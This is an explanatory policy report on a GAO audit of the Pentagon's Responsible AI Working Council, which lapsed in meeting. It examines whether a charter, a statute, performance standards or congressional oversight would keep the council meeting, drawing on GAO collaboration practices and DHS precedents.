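A department that cannot identify its AI specialists will have trouble finding some to lend to the short-staffed Responsible AI Division.

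### How likely is the department to follow through?

GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter from its acting head to Hegseth dated 28 July 2026, said the Pentagon had implemented 67 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, below the government-wide rate of 77 percent.

The two earlier AI audits are consistent with that, with six of their ten recommendations closed. All six come from the 2022 audit, with which the department agreed in full. It agreed only in part with the 2023 audit, and none of those recommendations are closed. Full agreement may therefore be a good sign for the charter, but two audits are very few to judge from, and the 2023 recommendations are newer and depend on extra funding.

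The department took 17 months to issue the memo on AI vocabulary, one of the simplest things GAO asked for in 2022. If the council's charter also takes 17 months, the department will issue it in March 2028.

The charter also competes for attention with many other GAO recommendations. The department had 1,567 open in July 2026, and GAO had marked 53 of them as priorities. GAO asked Hegseth to concentrate on military readiness, buying and modernizing weapons, and managing finances and fraud. A charter for an AI working group does not fit easily into any of these areas. Even priority status would not guarantee action. Of the 79 recommendations that were priorities in May 2025, the department implemented only 17 over roughly the next year.

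### What Congress can do

Congress can start by asking questions. Oliverio reports that Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, raised a concern about accountability at a May 2025 hearing on the Pentagon's AI work. The council had not met for months by then. If a member had asked when it last met, the department would have had to explain the lapse well over a year before GAO reported it.

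Lawmakers can also seek a new review from GAO, which may open one at the direction of either house or at the request of a committee with jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies*. A follow-up review could establish whether the council had kept meeting, which GAO's yearly check on the charter might not.

The strongest option is a law requiring the council to meet regularly. GAO works with Congress to put its recommendations into legislation, and the annual defense authorization bill is the obvious place for one about the Pentagon. Congress has already required the AI Futures Steering Committee to meet at least every three months. It could do the same for the council, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive the requirement. The drawback is that only Congress could then change the schedule, even if the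 council needed a different one or the department found a better forum.

### Where things stood in late November 2026

In the weeks after the audit, the office responsible for the charter was changing its name to "Super Intelligence Office". Newsroom America's report of the 13 November announcement says the change would take further weeks to reach the department's digital systems and component headquarters. The announcement did not mention GAO's recommendations.

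The office is still bound by what the department agreed to, despite its new name. But the charter could be harder to find, because the council might receive it under a name that no longer contains "AI."

GAO's public database is the best place to look for news of a charter, but it may lag well behind events. Its entry for the unfinished 2022 recommendation records developments from September 2024, August 2025 and August 2026, about a year apart. If the CDAO signed a charter without publishing it, outsiders might not learn of it until the autumn of 2027.

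## What would a charter have to say, and would it keep the council meeting?

A charter would make it harder for a months-long gap between meetings to go unnoticed, but it could not guarantee that the council meets. How much it would help depends on its clauses. Hicks's 2021 memo and the Pathway already cover some of what a charter normally settles, as the table shows.

| Clause | What it settles | What the council has now |
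|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who created the body, and whether it decides or only advises | The 2021 memo, under which the council advises |
| Members | Which offices have seats, and at what rank | About 20 offices under the memo; Responsible AI leads under the Pathway |
| Chair | Who calls the meetings, and who steps in when that person is away | The CDAO runs the council, but neither document names a chair |
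| Duties | What the body must produce | Four tasks that fell due in 2021, plus progress reports under the Pathway |
| Reporting line | Who receives its advice and its unresolved problems | The CDAO's governing council |
| Meetings | How often the body must meet | No known rule |
| Quorum | How many members must attend before the body can act | No known rule |
| Records | Who keeps minutes, and who can read them | A general department rule on preserving committee papers |
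| Renewal | When someone must review the charter or let it expire | No known rule |

The missing schedule and the unnamed chair matter most for the gap in meetings, because together they meant that no specific person had to call one by a set date.

GAO recommended defining the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency. A charter could do that without mentioning quorum, records or renewal, but those clauses would still be useful. With about 20 seats, a high quorum would let a few absences cancel a meeting, while a very low one would let the council agree on advice when the services that have to follow it are absent. Auditors could find the date of the last meeting in the minutes, whereas officials could tell them only that it was in "late 2024."

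### GAO's collaboration practices

GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) lists eight practices that help organizations work together, whether they are separate agencies or components of the same one:

- define common outcomes;
- ensure accountability;
- bridge organizational cultures, for example by agreeing on terms;
- identify and sustain leadership;
- clarify roles and responsibilities;
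- include relevant participants;
- leverage resources and information, including staff and funding;
- develop and update written guidance and agreements.

A charter belongs under the last of these practices, but it can also record what members have agreed about the other seven. However, a written staffing plan does not provide the staff, and GAO treats leadership and resources as separate practices.

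GAO published an earlier version of the list in 2012. It checked and updated that version using published research and interviews with nine specialists and six award-winning senior executives, then searched 58 of its earlier reports for examples of the practices in use. The list draws on a lot of experience, but it cannot show how much difference a charter makes because GAO did not compare groups that had charters with similar groups that lacked them.

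GAO also accepts that some groups can do without formal written agreements, but it considers such agreements most useful over the long term, especially when leaders change. This is a good argument for a council charter, since the CDAO had three heads during the gap. A new head who received a charter in April 2025 would have seen a meeting schedule in it, instead of having to hear about the council from someone who remembered it.

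Written agreements also go out of date. The State and Commerce departments signed a memorandum in 2021 on helping US businesses abroad, and GAO approved of it because it covered leadership, resources and roles and included a method for updating it. GAO criticized the two departments' instructions for a related program, which described roles but included no method for updating them. The council's charter would need an update clause more than most, because the CDAO's supervisor and name have changed since August 2025.

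It is unclear whether GAO's auditors formally measured the council against the eight practices, since neither Bot Mutiny nor EconoTimes reports that they did. The recommendation's request for "roles, responsibilities" closely matches the fifth practice, but none of the questions GAO lists under the eight practices is about meeting frequency. The auditors probably added it because this council had stopped meeting.

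### Do the department's own rules require a charter?

The Pentagon's general rules for internal committees do not require a charter. The rules are in *DoD Intergovernmental and Intragovernmental Committee Management Program* (2009), a Department of Defense instruction last amended in April 2019. They cover councils that consist entirely of federal officials and operate for at least 12 months. The Responsible AI Working Council, which has existed since May 2021, meets both conditions.

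The instruction gives several duties to the department's most senior officials, including the under secretaries and the secretaries of the military departments. They must:

- keep a list of committees that operate for more than 12 months;
- give committees "adequate support," which can include money, staff and access to decision makers;
- issue whatever operating procedures a committee needs to run efficiently;
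- close a committee when its work is finished or obsolete, or when another body has taken it over.

None of these duties sets a minimum number of meetings or requires anyone to report that a committee has stopped meeting. An idle council could stay on the list for years and look like an active one. The duty to issue operating procedures comes closest to requiring a charter, but the senior official decides whether a committee needs them.

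The council's members could use the support duty to argue that filling only three of ten authorized posts is not adequate. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, probably now owes the council that support, because the CDAO reports to him. The instruction does not define "adequate," so he could disagree.

Under the instruction, officials are to close the council if the cross-functional team that Congress created takes over the council's work. A charter that listed the council's specific duties would help them judge whether the team was doing all of that work.

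The Department of Defense also requires committees to preserve their reports and working papers and to send the Pentagon Library an electronic copy of every unclassified report, so any unclassified report by the council should be there. The department's instruction does not mention minutes, so the council may have no record of who attended or what members agreed to.

The Army is somewhat stricter. Its internal committees operate under "charters or policies," according to the U.S. Army's *Army Intergovernmental and Intragovernmental Committee Management Program*. A regulation the U.S. Army (2026) issued on 1 May lists committees in a table headed "Charter/Full Committee Name." But a policy can take the place of a charter, and the 2021 memo might qualify as a policy.

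The council would have more trouble passing the test in GAO's *DHS Information Sharing*, which reviewed groups that exchange information in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). GAO counted a group as formally established if it had a charter or a memorandum of understanding, its own funding, or a basis in law. The Responsible AI council has no charter or basis in law. It would pass only if it had its own funding, which no public source mentions, or if GAO accepted an order from the Deputy Secretary as equivalent to a memorandum of understanding among the members.

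### What other groups put in their charters

The Pentagon writes charters for much less prominent bodies. The *DoD WEB.mil Steering Committee Charter*, for example, covers a committee that handles requests for products and services for the department's public websites. Under its purpose clause, the committee ensures that members identify, document and discuss every proposed request "in a structured manner." The council could adopt a similar clause for the problems that Responsible AI leads raise. Each problem would then have an entry in a log, and members could see which ones nobody had answered.

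Two charters from ATARC, a nonprofit that runs working groups on government technology, are useful comparisons for clauses on authority and meetings. ATARC is outside the government, so its groups do not have to fit into a chain of command.

ATARC's *Agentic AI Working Group Charter* (2026) leaves final decisions to the group's co-chairs and ATARC's support staff. If a member misses a meeting, the others decide without that member, who can ask them to reconsider. This rule would suit the council because it would keep one absent service from holding up the council's advice. The CDAO could reasonably have the final say over what the council recommends, but the Army and the Navy would still decide how to spend their own budgets.

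The same charter schedules meetings for every other Wednesday from 11:00 to noon. ATARC's *AI and Data Policy Working Group Charter* (2024) is looser, calling for monthly meetings from 2024 to 2025 "or until amended by ATARC Support." A similar clause in a Pentagon charter would let the CDAO reduce the schedule whenever it was busy, which is roughly what happened in late 2024. The charter could prevent this by requiring the governing council to approve any change.

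Meeting every two weeks would be too much for a council of colonels and senior civilians with other jobs. If members often missed meetings, everyone would soon get used to ignoring the schedule. Quarterly meetings are more realistic, and Congress set the same minimum for the AI Futures Steering Committee.

### A hypothetical charter, applied to the gap

Suppose the council had received a charter with two rules in early 2024. The department has published no charter like this.

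1. The council meets at least once in every calendar quarter.
2. If a quarter passes without a meeting, the CDAO's staff send a written notice within 14 days to every member of the council and of the governing council. The notice gives the reason and the date of the next meeting.

Officials dated the gap only from "late 2024," so the table covers two possibilities.

| Quarter | If the council last met between October and December 2024 | If it last met in September 2024 |
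|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | No notice | Notice by 14 January 2025 |
| January–March 2025 | Notice by 14 April 2025 | Second notice by 14 April 2025 |
| April–June 2025 | Second notice by 14 July 2025 | Third notice by 14 July 2025 |
| July–September 2025 | No notice, since the council met in August | No notice, since the council met in August |

In the first case, the lapse would have been documented by mid-April 2025, about four months before the council resumed and 18 months before GAO's audit report. Douglas Matty, who took over as CDAO that month, would have learned of it almost immediately. Joint Staff and Air Force officials who were struggling to coordinate their work could have cited the notice when they asked for a meeting.

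The rule about giving a reason might have had the most effect. In January 2025 the CDAO's staff could have cited the generative AI toolkit, but by April or July they would have needed a better reason.

The CDAO chairs the governing council, so a notice addressed only to the chair would go to the head of the office that had failed to hold the meeting. The governing council also took over the work of more than 20 working groups and forums in 2022, according to DefenseScoop, so its members might overlook a notice about one small group. A stronger charter would require a copy to go to the Deputy Secretary after two consecutive missed quarters. In the first case, that copy would have arrived in mid-July 2025, only weeks before the working council started meeting again anyway.

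The quarterly rule would also let a council go 181 days without a meeting, if it met on 1 October and then on 31 March. A limit of 100 days between meetings would prevent this. If the council had last met on 15 October 2024, it would have broken the 100-day limit on 23 January 2025, more than two months before it would have broken the quarterly rule.

Both versions rely on the CDAO's staff to report their own failure, and a team too busy to arrange a meeting might not send the notice either. But writing one paragraph takes far less time than preparing a meeting, and members could see from their own calendars that a notice was due. The charter could also let any three members call a meeting, so the council would not depend entirely on one office.

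### Written rules that were not enough

The closest parallel to the council's lapse is at DHS, where the Joint Requirements Council looks for equipment and other capabilities that several parts of the department could share. The DHS council began in 2003 and stopped meeting in 2006, after its chair received other duties, according to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2023). DHS revived it in 2014, six years after GAO recommended doing so.

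Travis Masters, a GAO director, told Federal News Network that the first council "didn't have management support and kind of died on the vine." GAO's history of the council mentions no charter for this early period, so the case is better evidence of why such bodies lapse than of whether a charter prevents it. A clause naming a deputy chair would have dealt with the immediate cause, but not with the staff shortage that GAO found in 2008.

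The revived council was much better equipped, with a directive setting out its responsibilities, 14 senior members, and a director with permanent staff. Its chair rotated each year among eight components, so one person's reassignment could no longer stop the meetings. In 2016 GAO judged the council's approach generally sound.

By 2023, however, GAO found that DHS leaders had not met with the council since 2015. They also had not helped review the shared capabilities that the council had marked for their attention. DHS planned to move the council from the Secretary's office to a position under a logistics office, which GAO warned could limit its independence. The revived council had the rules and staff that the Pentagon's council lacks, but DHS leaders still did not pay attention to it.

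DHS agreed with all six recommendations GAO made in that audit, but for two of them it described actions that GAO thought would not achieve what GAO had asked for. The Pentagon could similarly issue a charter that says little about meetings.

Even a law may not be enough to keep the council meeting. Congress required the Pentagon's senior presidential appointees to take training on cross-functional teams within three months of their appointment. By June 2019, none of the 24 officials had taken the training or received a waiver, according to Government Executive's *Defense Department Inaction Is Hurting Effort to Improve Pentagon Efficiency* (2019). One cross-functional team had no budget for that fiscal year, and the Chief Management Officer's office and the Joint Staff each believed the other was responsible for it. A charter can at least prevent such confusion by naming the office that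 funds the council.

Leaders can also close a body that has a charter. In a March memo, the Department of Defense (2025) ordered a 45-day review of its advisory committees to decide which to keep, merge or end. The criteria included cost and fit with the leadership's priorities. If reviewers recommended ending a committee that the law requires, they also had to draft a legislative proposal. The department manages advisory committees under separate rules, so the review probably did not include the Responsible AI council. But it took place during the gap in the council's meetings, and it shows that a law protects a committee better than a charter does.

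### What could help besides a charter

There is some evidence that charters help. GAO's *DOD Priority Recommendations* credits the Pentagon with three actions to "institutionalize and sustain" cooperation on reform: a charter for the Defense Business Council, a senior management body; a framework for reporting on reforms; and guidance on common definitions. GAO decided that the three together met the intent of its recommendation, but that does not show how much the charter contributed or whether the Defense Business Council would have stopped meeting without it.

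The Responsible AI council does not strictly need a charter to meet, since it apparently met for about three years without one. A charter would matter most when the organizers have other priorities, as they did in late 2024.

Making meetings part of someone's job evaluation would put more pressure on the organizers. When the Department of Agriculture was taking over an animal disease research laboratory, it wrote the successful transfer into the performance standards of the leaders and staff involved, according to GAO's collaboration guide. The CDAO could likewise write four meetings a year, with a published summary of each, into the performance standards of the official who chairs the council. The official would then have a personal reason to hold meetings even when a toolkit was due.

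Members also need a reason to attend. A charter can require senior officers to come, but if the meetings aren't useful they may send deputies who have no authority to agree to anything. In a 2014 study of interagency groups, GAO found that successful practices included choosing "early wins," reporting progress openly and revisiting the group's goals. For an early win, the council could work on a problem that components described to GAO's auditors, such as opaque vendor models or the lack of tools on classified networks. Progress on either would give several members a result to report to their offices after one or two meetings.
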